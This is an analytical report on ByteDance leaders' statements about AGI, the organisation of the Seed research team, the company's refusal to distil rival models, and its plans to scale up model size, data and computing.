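# What ByteDance's leaders say about artificial general intelligence, and about safety

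## Who speaks for ByteDance on AI, and how their words become public

ByteDance is a Chinese technology company based in Beijing. It owns the video app TikTok, its Chinese counterpart Douyin, and Doubao, a chatbot comparable to OpenAI's ChatGPT. Its leaders say they are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Developers define the term differently. OpenAI, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* (2025), defines AGI as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks. No known statement by a ByteDance leader defines it. Zhu Wenjia, a manager in the company's AI research team, came closest in a December 2026 speech, which appears in full in 凤凰网科技's *字节Seed首次系统披露AGI路线* (2026). Zhu said that if AGI arrives, it could help people cure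 diseases, discover new materials and find new laws of physics, but these hopes don't provide a way to decide whether a particular system counts as AGI.

Zhu also used the English phrase "Frontier Labs" for the labs ahead of ByteDance, but did not name them. 邓 and 张 (2026), in *字节Seed首次分享大模型技术思考和路线*, took him to mean companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The phrase usually refers to the developers of the most capable models.

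### The speakers and the research team

Liang Rubo has been chief executive since 2021. (He is not Liang Wenfeng, who founded the rival AI company DeepSeek.) He started ByteDance with his college roommate, Zhang Yiming, and once oversaw its human resources. He presents the company's goals to staff at all-hands meetings, and the heads of AI research report to him. His statements come closer to company policy than those of anyone else who speaks about AI at ByteDance.

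Zhang holds no office at ByteDance, but a remark of his to the company's researchers probably has the force of an instruction. In 2021 he resigned as chief executive and chairman and, as sources told Qu and Feng in *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming quits company board, but remains powerful*, gave up his board seat to Liang. He kept his shares, a 21% stake that Fortune (2024) valued at more than $40 billion. Investors and former executives told The Information that these shares carry extra votes and give him effective control. He also seems to have stayed involved in the company's affairs. Osawa reported in 2021, in *Zhang Yiming Still Oversees ByteDance, Despite Stepping Back*, that he still took part in high-level management. More recently, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance's All-In Strategy on AI Development*, he has been meeting AI researchers often and studying technical papers with the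 help of a dedicated research team.

Those researchers work in a department called Seed, which ByteDance set up in early 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, to build foundation models, the large general-purpose models that AI products run on. A separate division, Flow, builds the products. The best known is Doubao, which ByteDance launched in August 2023. Doubao is the name of both the chatbot and the models behind it. The overseas version, once called Cici, is now Dola. By November 2024 the Doubao app had 56 million monthly users, about half the Chinese total for such products, according to figures from the research agency QuestMobile in Yicai Global's *ByteDance Sets Up AGI Research Team, Report Says*. Seed's head reports directly to top management, and its staff have a separate incentive scheme, which 邓 and 张 call "Doubao shares".

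Wu Yonghui, who leads Seed, joined ByteDance in early 2025 after 17 years at Google, where he was a vice president. Two ByteDance employees told Osawa and Victor, in *Veteran Google Researcher Joins ByteDance as AI Rivalry Intensifies*, that he was one of the key researchers in charge of the Gemini models. Zhu had run Seed until then, and the press at first disagreed about who was now in charge. The Chinese outlet Jiemian, cited in TechNode's *Former Google DeepMind VP joins ByteDance as Seed team research lead* (2025), compared Wu's post to a chief scientist's and said Zhu still led Seed. Insiders told another outlet that Wu was replacing him. When asked, ByteDance confirmed neither version outright. It said Wu would concentrate on basic research and Zhu on applying the models, and that both would report to Liang, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance Adjusts AI Department “Seed”, Yonghui Wu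 Becomes New Head*. Clearer evidence comes from South China Morning Post's *ByteDance restructures AI division, hiring new expert from Google amid DeepSeek pressure*, which cites employees with access to ByteDance's internal system. They said several team leaders now reported to Wu instead of Zhu, including the head of research and the man who had led development of the Doubao language model.

ByteDance reorganised Seed again in August 2026. TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) lists four new departments, two of them for post-training, the later stage of a model's training that shapes its skills and behaviour. According to a machine-translated article on the brokerage site Webull, a weak source, one of the two is Zhu's old application team under a new name, and all four heads report to Wu. By December Zhu's title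 was head of post-training for large models. In his December speech he explained ByteDance's investment policy and its attitude to risk. His job, though senior, would not by itself entitle him to do either, so he presumably had clearance from above.

### Three kinds of source

The strongest evidence is a speech that the company publishes in full, and Zhu's is the main example. He gave it on 3 December 2026 at the award ceremony for ByteDance's scholarships for young researchers, and Seed released the text the next day. 邓 and 张 describe it as the first time since Seed's founding that any of its managers had systematically explained the team's technical thinking to outsiders, which means that Wu had not done so either. With a full text, readers know the speaker's exact words. They can also learn from what is missing, because either the speaker or whoever cleared the text chose to leave it out.

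邓 and 张 published a careful 25-point summary on the day of the speech, but it differs from the official text. It omits Zhu's opening remarks on how quickly AI had gone from winning competition medals in mathematics to solving famous open problems. Zhu also estimated that a developer who wants 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of good synthetic training data may have to generate 1,000 trillion, but the summary gives the larger number as a quantity of computing resources. The summary also includes two things that the official text lacks, a comparison of Seed's robotics work with OpenAI's and a mention of robotics progress that ByteDance has not disclosed. The reporters may have added these from their own knowledge, or Seed may have trimmed the speech before releasing it. The "full text" is therefore best taken as the version that ByteDance stands behind, which may not be a word-for-word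 transcript.

Some of Liang's speeches were public too. 快科技's *字节跳动梁汝波：攀登AI高峰是字节当下最重要的事情* (2026) summarises one he gave to customers of ByteDance's cloud business in June 2026, and Yicai Global's *China’s ByteDance to Invest More in Enterprise Market as AI Agents Mature* reports on one he gave at an event for the company's office software in September. An audience heard him, so a misquotation would be easy to challenge, but the press summaries leave out most of what he said.

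The second kind of source is excerpts from ByteDance's all-hands meetings. The meetings are private, but the company has sometimes posted selected passages on social media afterwards. A posted passage is good evidence that Liang said the words and that the company wanted the public to read them. It doesn't show how much of the meeting the subject took up, what came before and after, or what anyone asked.

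Finally, some remarks reach the press through unnamed employees or by a route that the press does not disclose. Zhang's best-known recent statement is one of these. According to TechNode's *Zhang Yiming Says ByteDance’s Seed Team Won’t Rely on AI Distillation* (2026), he "reportedly told" Seed in July 2026 not to rely on distillation (training a model on the outputs of another). A report like this can establish the gist of a decision but rarely its wording, and readers cannot judge the informant's memory or motives. Sometimes even the type of source is unclear. 第一财经's *张一鸣定调坚持自研后，字节开了一场全员会* (2026) gives no source for its account of the 6 August staff meeting beyond stating that the newspaper "learned" of it, which could describe either a leak or a call from the press office.

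Unlike most leaked remarks, Zhang's was later confirmed, which makes it more credible. Liang took the same line in August, according to 第一财经, and Zhu defended it openly in December.

When an excerpt from a ByteDance all-hands meeting omits a subject, that is weak evidence that nobody raised it. These meetings cover e-commerce, TikTok, hiring and pay as well as AI, and outsiders read only a few paragraphs. An omission is informative only if whoever chose the excerpt would have included the subject had it come up. Press officers choose passages that suit the company's message and reporters choose news, so either could easily leave out a sober remark about the risks of AI. However, US officials have worried for years about who controls TikTok, which would have given ByteDance good reason to publish any reassuring remarks its chief executive made about safety. A subject's absence from the company's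 own excerpts is therefore probably slightly stronger evidence than its absence from a leak. It is much weaker evidence than absence from a full text.

### The record from January 2024 to February 2025

ByteDance came late to chatbots. Baidu released its own in March 2023 and Alibaba followed in April, months before ByteDance released Doubao. Liang raised this at an all-staff meeting on 30 January 2024. *TikTok owner ByteDance’s chief warns against mediocrity as AI brings disruption* (Ye, 2024), which drew on the company's own post about the meeting, reports that he said fast growth had made ByteDance less efficient and that it had paid too little attention to groundbreaking AI. Liang complained that some start-ups spotted new projects on the code-sharing site GitHub at once and then bought them or formed partnerships with them. As an example of slackness at ByteDance, he said a team had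 forecast 1,000 person-days for a task that, after a proper review, needed 15. He warned that if this went on, ByteDance would become a "mediocre organization", as *ByteDance CEO is mad at his employees for missing the AI wave* (Lim, 2024) translates it.

Reports differ on how serious a lapse Liang was admitting to. In Lim's article, and in South China Morning Post's *ByteDance CEO berates staff for reacting too slowly to ChatGPT*, he says that employees began to discuss ChatGPT only in 2023. OpenAI had launched it at the end of November 2022, so ByteDance may have lost no more than a few weeks. In an English article reposted on the portal 网易, he says that the company's semi-annual technical review had no discussion of GPT, the series of models underneath ChatGPT, until 2023, five years after OpenAI released the first of them. This harsher version is probably right, since Liang made the same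 point about the same review a year later. The repost also quotes him as saying "We are not sensitive enough to external changes", whereas in the other two articles he scolds his employees. All three accounts are of the same meeting and apparently draw on the same company excerpts, so the differences arose in selection and translation.

These passages describe AI as a trend that a slow organisation had missed. Liang's goal for 2024 was to strengthen the company's sense of crisis. His remedies concerned management; for instance, he promised to widen the gap in rewards between the best and worst performers.

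A memo from late 2024 set out Liang's objectives for the fourth quarter. Employees who had seen it described it to Feng and Jiang for *ByteDance to expand popular chatbot but sees AI video as more important*, and ByteDance declined to comment. (The reporters' newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*, belongs to Alibaba, which competes with ByteDance in AI.) The objectives were commercial. ByteDance was to extend its lead in its main generative AI applications, which produce text, images or video, and to "reinforce several vertical fields", meaning products for particular industries or uses. One ranking that November placed Doubao second in the world among AI chatbots by monthly users, behind ChatGPT. The Chinese outlet 36Kr reported in the same week that ByteDance expected chatbots to grow slowly and was giving priority to video generation. Nothing in the quoted lines concerns AGI, but two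 phrases from a leaked memo are very weak evidence.

Within a few weeks, long-range research became more prominent. In January 2025 Yicai Global reported that ByteDance had set up a team for AGI research. This was probably Seed Edge, a unit for exploratory work that dates from early 2025. Zhu later explained that ByteDance exempted the unit from performance reviews and quarterly targets to protect long-term projects. Also in January, DeepSeek, a much smaller Chinese company, released R1, which rivalled leading American models at far lower cost. DeepSeek's app overtook Doubao as the most popular chatbot in China.

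Liang addressed the staff again on 13 February. He said the leading AI start-ups had begun work between 2018 and 2021, while ByteDance did not start discussing models such as GPT in its technical review until 2023. *ByteDance’s Slow AI Response Puts Chinese Internet Giant at a Disadvantage* (Lv, 2025) recounts that he then discussed DeepSeek. Its R1 model was notable for working through a long chain of reasoning before it answered. Liang pointed out that this was not new, because OpenAI had released a model of that type the previous September. He said ByteDance had seen the importance of the change but moved too slowly, and could have had similar results sooner if it had paid more attention. This admission was more specific than the one in 2024, because it described a failure to act on a technical advance that the company had understood.

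He also set goals for the year. The first was the "intelligence ceiling" (智能上限), ByteDance's phrase for the highest capability its models could reach. Lv translates it as the "upper limits" of intelligence. Liang ranked it above chasing daily users for any one product, including Doubao. Pandaily, drawing on a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost, also puts it first in a list of three. The second goal was new ways for people to interact with AI. The two accounts differ on the third, which is economies of scale in one and network effects in the other, possibly two translations of the same Chinese expression. Pandaily's article isn't reliable on every point, since it dates Wu's arrival a year too early, but the two accounts agree closely enough on the first goal to rely on them for it.

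Liang does not use the term AGI in either account of that day, or say how anyone would measure progress towards the ceiling. Zhu was still using the phrase in December 2026. The ranking of research above products was less stable. Sun (2026) reports that by the all-hands meeting of January 2026, the peak Liang wanted staff to climb was the Doubao/Dola assistant.

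## The goal: AGI in the long run, a leading assistant in the short run

On 29 January 2026, at ByteDance's first all-hands meeting of the year, Liang gave staff the theme 勇攀高峰, which English reports translate as "scaling new heights". "Scaling" here means climbing, not building larger models with more data and computing power. According to 证券时报's *时隔四年，字节跳动CEO梁汝波再发全员信*, Liang said the AI era held many important opportunities and ByteDance should pursue the most important one, the highest peak. In the short term, he said, that peak was the Doubao/Dola assistant.

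快科技 also includes the words "in the short term". The fullest English account, TMTPost's *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI*, omits them, which makes the assistant sound like the whole ambition. With those words, Liang's statement allows for a higher peak later. He doesn't say what that peak would be or use the term AGI in any of the three accounts.

### Liang's case for hurrying

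According to TMTPost, Liang said that a major opportunity in computing had come every 15 to 20 years, and that Microsoft, Google and Apple had succeeded by seizing the ones created by the PC, the web and the mobile phone. He said few companies get a chance at each new opportunity, and those that succeeded in the previous one are better placed. Apple came to mobile from the PC and Google from the web, and he thought both, especially Google, were now in a good position in AI. He also said these opportunities were closing faster. Competition over the PC lasted more than a decade, but by 2011, four years after the iPhone appeared, it was clear that iPhone and Android had won.

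Three earlier peaks are weak evidence for a pattern, and the claim that openings close faster rests on only two of them. The point about incumbents is also flattering to ByteDance, which built its business on mobile phones. More importantly, the argument fits poorly with Liang's statement to staff in August that ByteDance would keep building its own language models and accept being behind for a while. If the opening in AI began with ChatGPT in November 2022 and lasted about four years, as it did in mobile, it would close around the end of 2026.

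On 23 June Liang repeated the theme publicly, in a video speech to customers of Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. He called climbing the AI peak the company's most important task, and said ByteDance had spent several years narrowing its range of businesses to concentrate on AI, and within AI on the capability of its models. 财闻's *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：收缩业务宽度，全面聚焦AI，“勇攀AI高峰”成年度关键词* (2026) adds that he said serving customers well through Volcano Engine's model service, which rents models to other companies, would be an important sign that ByteDance had really mastered large models. This is a commercial test, and he was speaking to the customers it concerns. According to 王's *梁汝波：字节跳动2026年将“攀登AI高峰”* (2026), he also told them that the AI industry was still at an early stage and should get back to fundamentals and real uses.

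Liang spoke again on 15 September, at a conference for Feishu, ByteDance's office software. This time he said that AI stood far above the three earlier peaks in IT, according to 财联社's *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：过去50年IT领域共出现四次发展高峰，AI高峰远超前三次* (2026). He used the size of this change to argue for Feishu. 财经网's *字节CEO称办公协同领域将迎质的飞跃* (2026) reports that he gave the example of Microsoft, which moved from Office to Office 365 to Teams as technology changed. He considered Microsoft's position in office software even more secure than its position in operating systems. He expected AI to bring a similar leap. ByteDance had recently combined the Doubao, Feishu and Volcano Engine businesses, and 钛媒体's *字节跳动CEO梁汝波：豆包、飞书与火山引擎整合后，将加大企业市场投入* (2026) says he promised to put more resources into the enterprise market.

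### From the PC to the scientific revolution

ByteDance's leaders made stronger claims about AI's importance as the year went on. In January Liang said AI was at least as important as the PC and the internet. In June he said its effect would be at least as great as that of the PC, the web or mobile, and in September he placed it far above all three. In December Zhu said it would be more disruptive than the PC and the web, and might equal or exceed the scientific revolution of the 16th and 17th centuries.

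Some of this growth is a matter of wording. Liang had already implied in January that AI was the highest peak when he said each peak was higher than the last, and 钛媒体 reports that in September he called AI's peak only "higher", not "far higher". Zhu was also a different speaker, addressing young researchers. But the technology had changed too. Zhu said AI had solved famous mathematical problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, and Liang could not have cited such results in January.

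Zhu gave the fullest account of what ByteDance hopes AGI will do. He hoped it would cure diseases, find new materials, reveal physical laws and help people explore the universe. He said its value would be hard to estimate, and that this was why ByteDance had committed itself to AGI and to the "intelligence ceiling".

He also described work in these fields, which ByteDance began around 2020. According to the text that 凤凰网科技 published, BAMBOO, an AI system ByteDance designed for research on battery electrolytes, helped the carmaker BYD produce a battery that gains 400 kilometres of range in five minutes of charging. ByteDance has also spun off its drug-discovery team as a company, Anew Labs, which has four drugs in preclinical development. These projects show that ByteDance is acting on its interest in science, but they have little bearing on AGI, because BAMBOO and tools like it each do one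 kind of scientific job. A result that Zhu said Seed would soon publish is more relevant. In that work, a general-purpose model ran a research workflow and designed proteins for several targets, and an outside contract laboratory confirmed the designs. Even there, part of the work relied on Protenix, a specialised ByteDance model that predicts protein structure.

Zhu finished by saying that this time felt different, and then, in English, "Because it is there." The climber George Mallory is usually credited with saying this when a reporter asked why he wanted to climb Everest. The quotation fits Liang's theme, but it gives a reason unlike the others the two men offered. Liang had argued that the climb would move the company forward, and Zhu that it would benefit humanity. Zhu probably meant the quotation to appeal to the ambitions of the students in front of him.

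### "Trading computation for intelligence"

Liang says that ByteDance has always used one method, which he calls "trading computation for intelligence" (计算换智能). In January he gave the example of recommendation feeds. ByteDance's early apps selected new items for each user at every refresh, which took far more computing than showing everyone the same page. The company kept doing this because it gave users a better experience. Computing power has since become cheaper, and in Liang's account large AI models are a better technology for applying the same method, since a model generally improves when its developer uses more computation to train it or lets it calculate for longer before answering.

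Zhu also uses the phrase, but about research. He calls it the underlying logic of large models and connects it with the "Bitter Lesson", computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods that take advantage of more computing power eventually beat those that rely on human expertise.

The two uses are less alike than the common phrase makes them sound. A recommendation system uses computation to predict what a person will watch or read next, and the company can judge it by how long people stay. AGI would require competence across most intellectual work, which viewing time does not measure. The company's account of this history is also partly hindsight. In an all-staff letter of 29 June, which 证券时报 quotes, Liang wrote that ByteDance's method had been the same from the recommendation era to the AI era, but that the company had not previously emphasised this.

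At the staff meeting on 6 August, according to 每日经济新闻's *张一鸣定调后，字节开了一场全员会！* (2026), Liang listed three core businesses: AI, information platforms and transaction services. All three, he said, trade computation for intelligence to fulfil ByteDance's mission, "inspire creativity, enrich life". He hoped that Doubao would become a "backbone" (主干) business like Douyin, which brings customers to ByteDance's e-commerce and local services, so a backbone in this sense is a product with an audience large enough to support other businesses. ByteDance could achieve this ambition for a consumer platform without AGI.

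### Seed's priorities for 2026

The reported priorities in Seed's work plan for 2026 were to develop world models, keep the video generator Seedance near the top of its field, improve coding, and earn money from Doubao. Cheng's *ByteDance sets four AI priorities for 2026* adapts this account from reporting by 36Kr, which relied mostly on unnamed people close to the team.

A world model is an AI system that simulates an environment in which a person or robot can act and see the results. Wu told Seed to release at least one by the end of 2026 and to measure it against Google's Genie 3. ByteDance had started late, and one Seed member said its work was about 10% behind the best in the world in internal tests early in the year. Wu repeatedly said in internal meetings that the results fell short of expectations.

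In September, people familiar with the project said that Zhang was personally supervising a model that would generate interactive 3D video in real time for livestreams, short dramas and games. They expected an October release, though the date could change, and no report of one seems to have followed. 钛媒体's *通往AGI之路，字节要同时修两条*, which relays their account, interprets world models as ByteDance's second route to AGI, alongside language models. It also lists uses in Douyin, in ByteDance's virtual-reality headsets and in self-driving cars. Cheng's sources likewise said that Seed's newest world-model group was aiming at entertainment and games.

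Coding received the second-largest investment, because AI agents depend on it. Seed planned to let Seedance users change a video while the model was generating it. The plans for Doubao were the most openly commercial. Estimates of its daily users early in the year range from 140 million (QuestMobile) to 200 million (36Kr's sources), and serving so many people is expensive. ByteDance introduced paid plans in June at 68 to 500 yuan a month (about $10 to $74). Cheng reports that the company hoped to slow Doubao's growth and have it generate its own cash.

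Zhu's December speech barely overlaps with this list. He did not mention Doubao, Seedance or world models, and he discussed coding mainly as a field in which the frontier labs had advanced faster than ByteDance expected. He may have left out Doubao because selling subscriptions would have been out of place at a ceremony for young scientists. That explanation fits world models less well, since they are a research subject and Zhu did talk about robotics, a closely related one. Perhaps ByteDance did not want to draw attention to a project that was behind schedule.

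### Whether AGI or the products come first

ByteDance's leaders may want AGI and see products as a way to fund it, or they may want leading products and talk about AGI to explain their strategy and attract researchers.

The best evidence that ByteDance's leaders want AGI is that they have made sacrifices for it. Seed Edge, the exploratory unit, has no performance targets. 第一财经 reports that in August Liang defended in-house models by saying that solid technical foundations were key to achieving AGI in the long run. That policy leaves Doubao, the company's main AI product, with weaker models for now. The data budget for world models is weaker evidence. It is the largest for any of Seed's model types, but Cheng's sources put it at an eight-figure sum in yuan, which is less than $15 million.

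If AGI is the aim, however, it is hard to see why Liang would name an assistant as the peak, even for the short term, or judge ByteDance's models by how well they serve cloud customers. Doubao does not seem to be funding the research yet, since ByteDance was still trying to make it cover its own costs. The money presumably comes from older businesses such as Douyin and from borrowing. 钛媒体 reports a $29.6 billion loan from nearly 30 banks.

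The view that products come first explains Liang's speeches better. He made his largest claim for AI while promoting office software, and he doesn't mention AGI in the published accounts of his speeches to customers. It would also explain why neither he nor Zhu has defined AGI or given a date for it. Zhu says only that its development is still in the "prologue". By contrast, Seed had a deadline for matching Genie 3, and Dola, according to 36Kr, had a target of 30 million daily users by the end of 2026. But Zhu also has an honest reason not to give a date, since nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

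ByteDance's capital spending could serve either goal. 邓 and 张 cite a Bloomberg report from May that the company was considering capital expenditure of $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027, the latter about four times the 2025 figure. ByteDance can use data centres to train new models or to serve Doubao's users, and by June the Doubao models were already processing 180 trillion tokens a day.

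The two aims also support each other. Liang said in January that ByteDance's models would become more capable only if the company succeeded with both consumer assistants and model services. In December, Zhu listed the valuable data that frontier labs get from use of their products as one of their advantages. A lack of such data has hurt Seed. One of Cheng's sources said its coding models had struggled because ByteDance's own product teams avoided them, and a Seed employee said several departments now had to use Seed's models. So the two aims would lead to the same decision in most cases. They would conflict when computing power ran short and managers had to choose between serving Doubao's users and training a much larger model. None of the leaders has said publicly how ByteDance makes that choice.

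The leaders probably want AGI, but for now the assistant comes first in the company's plans. AGI has more influence on how Seed builds its models than on what ByteDance sells or how it measures success. According to the outlet 大厂日爆, whose account of the August meeting 凤凰网科技 relayed, ByteDance did not worry about the return because the market for large models was big enough, but held that "revenue is still important".

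## The route: in-house models, no distillation, and larger scale

In distillation, a developer sends a large set of questions and tasks to a strong model, the teacher, and saves its answers, along with its written reasoning where that is visible. The developer then trains its own model, the student, to produce the same text for the same tasks. The teacher may be a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through an API (a connection for software), or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Either way, the student gains much of the teacher's skill without its developer having to work out how to create it. According to 钛媒体, researchers at first used the technique mainly to compress large models into cheaper ones. A developer can still do this with a teacher of its own.

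In 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese companies of copying from its model Claude. It said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and it accused Alibaba of a still larger effort. In July the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that Chinese firms could face sanctions. The Next Web's *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* points out that Anthropic did not accuse ByteDance.

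### From OpenAI's outputs to a ban

ByteDance had trained on a rival's outputs before. In December 2023 The Verge reported, from internal documents, that the company had relied on OpenAI's API in nearly every phase of developing its language model, including training. Employees discussed how to "whitewash" the evidence and regularly used up their API allowance, according to a copy of the article on techyes (2023). OpenAI then suspended ByteDance's account (The Decoder, *OpenAI bans TikTok company Bytedance from ChatGPT due to possible data theft*). ByteDance denied breaking OpenAI's terms and said it had introduced safeguards in April 2023, according to Caixin's *ByteDance Rebuts Claims It Violated OpenAI Terms of Use* (2023).

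The Verge's documents partly support ByteDance, since they include an order to stop using GPT-generated text at any stage of model development. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarises in English a later account by the Chinese journalist Luo Yihang, which is more favourable to the company. Luo's unnamed sources said that some engineers had used GPT data in research on a smaller model, and that ByteDance began checking API use in April 2023 and then barred GPT text from its training data. They said the company also compared its models' answers with GPT's, partly to catch data annotators who were secretly using GPT. According to both accounts, a ban existed by the end of 2023. The Verge is the better source on how much copying came before the ban, because it had documents from the time.

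Seed's researchers reopened the question at least three times, according to Luo. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, some wanted to use outputs from American models. The idea gained support about a year later, when American labs were installing Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US export rules kept from Chinese companies. The fiercest debate came after Moonshot, a much smaller company than ByteDance, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones. This time some researchers proposed distilling only open-weight models as a compromise. That would need no fake accounts and carry less legal risk.

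Zhang rejected the compromise too. He told a Seed meeting in late July that ByteDance would not distil to speed up its language models, even if they fell behind its main Chinese competitors. He called for "long-termism and delayed gratification", according to the state-backed outlet The Paper, whose report Reuters relayed in *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports*. He had attended Seed's monthly technical reviews since late 2024 but mostly listened and asked questions, according to 钛媒体, so a direct ruling from him was unusual. Seed may still use ByteDance's own models as teachers. TechNode also cautions that the original report described a statement to Seed, not a company-wide ban on every form of distillation.

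Liang explained the policy to all staff on 6 August. *ByteDance Accepts AI Gap, Sticks With In-House Models* (Caixin, 2026) cites people familiar with the meeting, who said he called Doubao competitive and the video generator Seedance a leader in its field, but said the language models had fallen further behind the leading foreign ones. He said ByteDance would accept this gap for a time and keep building its own models. He described what mattered most as 动作不要变形, a sports phrase that means roughly "don't lose form under pressure". His reason, which 每日经济新闻 quotes, was that good technical foundations were key to achieving AGI in the long run.

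Liang had not used the term AGI in the published accounts of his earlier speeches. Here he used it to justify a sacrifice, but he didn't say how far behind ByteDance could fall, or for how long, before he would reconsider. The size of the gap is hard to judge from outside. The Next Web reports that Seed's coding model did worse than models from Zhipu and Moonshot, both much smaller Chinese companies. But Drecksler (2026), in *ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming rules out distillation on its AI models*, notes that Seed's newest language model, Seed 2.1 Pro, was missing from a leading independent ranking.

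### Zhu's two technical reasons

Zhu gave the technical case against distillation in his speech on 3 December. He acknowledged that it was the easiest way to release a fairly strong model within months, but argued that it would not last and would hide what Seed most needed to know.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a student model can learn from those steps as well as from the answer. Zhu expects future models to do more of their thinking in "latent space", meaning in internal numbers that never become text. What they do write will be harder to read, and so less useful for copying and for monitoring models for dangerous behaviour.

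Seed's own research makes this forecast plausible. In 2025 Seed released Ouro, a set of small models that pass information through the same layers several times. It followed Ouro with Recycler, a design that reuses a model's internal states so that less information is lost when the model reasons in words. 邓 and 张 mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an architecture similar to Ouro's. But a student model can also learn from final answers, working code and records of tool use, none of which requires readable reasoning. The ban also puts ByteDance at some disadvantage now, whereas the forecast is about future models.

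Zhu gave more weight to his other reason. He said that if a team adds several trillion tokens of good distilled data during post-training, the model improves quickly, but nobody can tell how well the team handled pre-training, the earlier stage in which the model learns from a huge body of data.

As a hypothetical example, suppose Seed pre-trains two base models, A and B, which differ only in how it filtered their data. After post-training on Seed's own material, A scores 60 on a coding test and B scores 50. The team learns that A's filter is better and uses it for the next model. Now suppose the team had also added distilled data from a teacher that scores 82, and A reached 80 and B reached 79, a difference that could be chance. Both models would be much better products, but Seed couldn't tell which filter was better and might choose B's if it were cheaper. The worse filter would then hold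 Seed back when it wanted to score above 82 and had no better teacher to copy.

A careful team could avoid some of this by testing its base models before adding distilled data, or by post-training a second copy without it. Zhu himself cited one measure that needs no post-training when he said that the pre-training loss of Seed's models (their error in predicting text) had fallen fairly quickly in 2026. But extra tests use computing power, and a low loss doesn't guarantee good reasoning or coding. Zhu also argues, more clearly in the summary by 邓 and 张 than in the official text, that a team learns no method from using data if it doesn't know how someone else constructed it. This seems the hardest part of his case to answer, because a team with a score of 80 and a release date has little reason to investigate why its own methods only reached 60.

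### TikTok and the dispute over motive

The Information, which broke the story of Zhang's ruling, also gave a political reason. In the passage that Pekingnology quotes, people close to ByteDance said one reason was its "complicated history with the U.S. government" over TikTok. According to Drecksler's summary, two employees who were at the meeting argued that training on the outputs of American models would bring new scrutiny from Washington. The next day, Liang dismissed reports of outside pressure as guesswork (瞎猜), and Luo's sources said TikTok had carried "almost zero" weight.

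Liang denied a stronger claim than The Information had made. 每日经济新闻 quotes him rejecting the idea that ByteDance was building its own models only because of outside pressure, but The Information had called TikTok just one of the reasons. He also had an interest in denying it, since a principled decision is better for morale than a forced one.

The Next Web points out that a 2023 policy cannot have been a response to sanctions first threatened in 2026. But TikTok was already in political trouble in the United States in 2023, and ByteDance also had OpenAI's terms of use to worry about. The ban on open-weight models is better evidence of a technical motive, because a company that only wanted to avoid trouble with Washington could have let its researchers learn from Chinese models. Even this evidence is imperfect, because White House official Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of improperly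 using Anthropic's latest model to train K3, and a ByteDance model distilled from K3 might have attracted the same complaint. The technical reasons probably mattered most, and TikTok's political trouble made the decision easier.

Luo says that after the July meeting Seed adopted an explicit rule against distilling open-weight models, including K3. 第一财经 reports that Seed also looks for unusual API use and filters data from open models more strictly, to stop researchers from quietly training on other companies' outputs. Outsiders cannot check how well this works. Anthropic can look for suspicious use of Claude, but no other company will see a researcher running an open-weight teacher model on ByteDance's own servers. Bought data is another weak point, because a supplier's staff may use a rival's chatbot to write it.

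### The bet on scale

Without distilling rivals' models, ByteDance needs another way to catch up, and Zhu proposed scale. He said that reaching the intelligence ceiling requires enough growth in model size, computing power and data. Small models may do well on everyday tasks, he said, but not on rare and difficult ones. ByteDance has taken no stake in any other company that builds general-purpose models because it wants to put its limited resources into making Seed's next base model larger.

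Zhu did not give a size, and the press reports conflict. Wallstreetcn's *Brute Force Yields Miracles* (2026), relaying the Chinese outlet LatePost, reported on 6 August that ByteDance was discussing a model with more than 5 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The plan was at an early stage, and ByteDance might never release the model. A day later the Financial Times reported that ByteDance was already pre-training a model with as many as 10 trillion, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale*. That would be close to industry estimates of about 8 trillion for Anthropic's Mythos 5. The reports may describe different projects, or rely on sources with different knowledge of the same one. On 20 August TechNode still described the 5-trillion plan as early-stage, and in December Zhu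 spoke of the larger model as something ByteDance had yet to achieve. There is good evidence that ByteDance intends to build a much bigger model, but not for either reported size.

A larger model also needs more data. Zhu repeated an industry guess that frontier labs pre-train on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use. He thought at least half of these might be synthetic, or written by AI models. He estimated that ten tokens are generated for every one kept, so the labs would have to generate about 1,000 trillion.

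The volume is less daunting than it sounds, because the Doubao models were processing 180 trillion tokens a day in June and would get through 1,000 trillion in under six days at that rate. But that figure probably includes text that users supply, and everyday chat is poor training material. Zhu said synthetic data must be dense in reasoning and logic, which takes a strong model to write. The ban on distillation makes scaling harder, because a company that refuses to use better models from outside must generate its data with its own weaker ones or pay people to produce it.

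Cheng reports in *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* that ByteDance has paid more than 1,000 people to evaluate data for Seedance alone, and that in June it began merging its scattered AI data teams into one large unit. According to Cheng, the data budget for world models and coding had reached eight figures in US dollars by early 2026. Cheng's other article puts the world-model budget at eight figures in yuan, which is worth about a seventh as much, so one of the two may be a mistake. By comparison, Anthropic spent more than $1 billion in 2025 on data for reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts.

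Zhu's other answer to limited resources was to get more from each chip. He said MegaScale, a training system ByteDance built in 2023, used over 55% of its chips' theoretical capacity, at least 1.3 times the rate of the main open-source alternative. Hyper-Connections, a Seed design from late 2024, widens the channels that carry information between a model's layers. In one test it made training 1.8 times faster, and DeepSeek later adapted the idea for its V4 model. Seed has also pre-trained one family of open-source models, Seed-OSS, on Chinese-made chips, and plans larger runs on the next generation of those chips. These contributions are real, but gains of this size would not offset a rival's better chips and several times as much data. Published methods like Hyper-Connections also help competitors.

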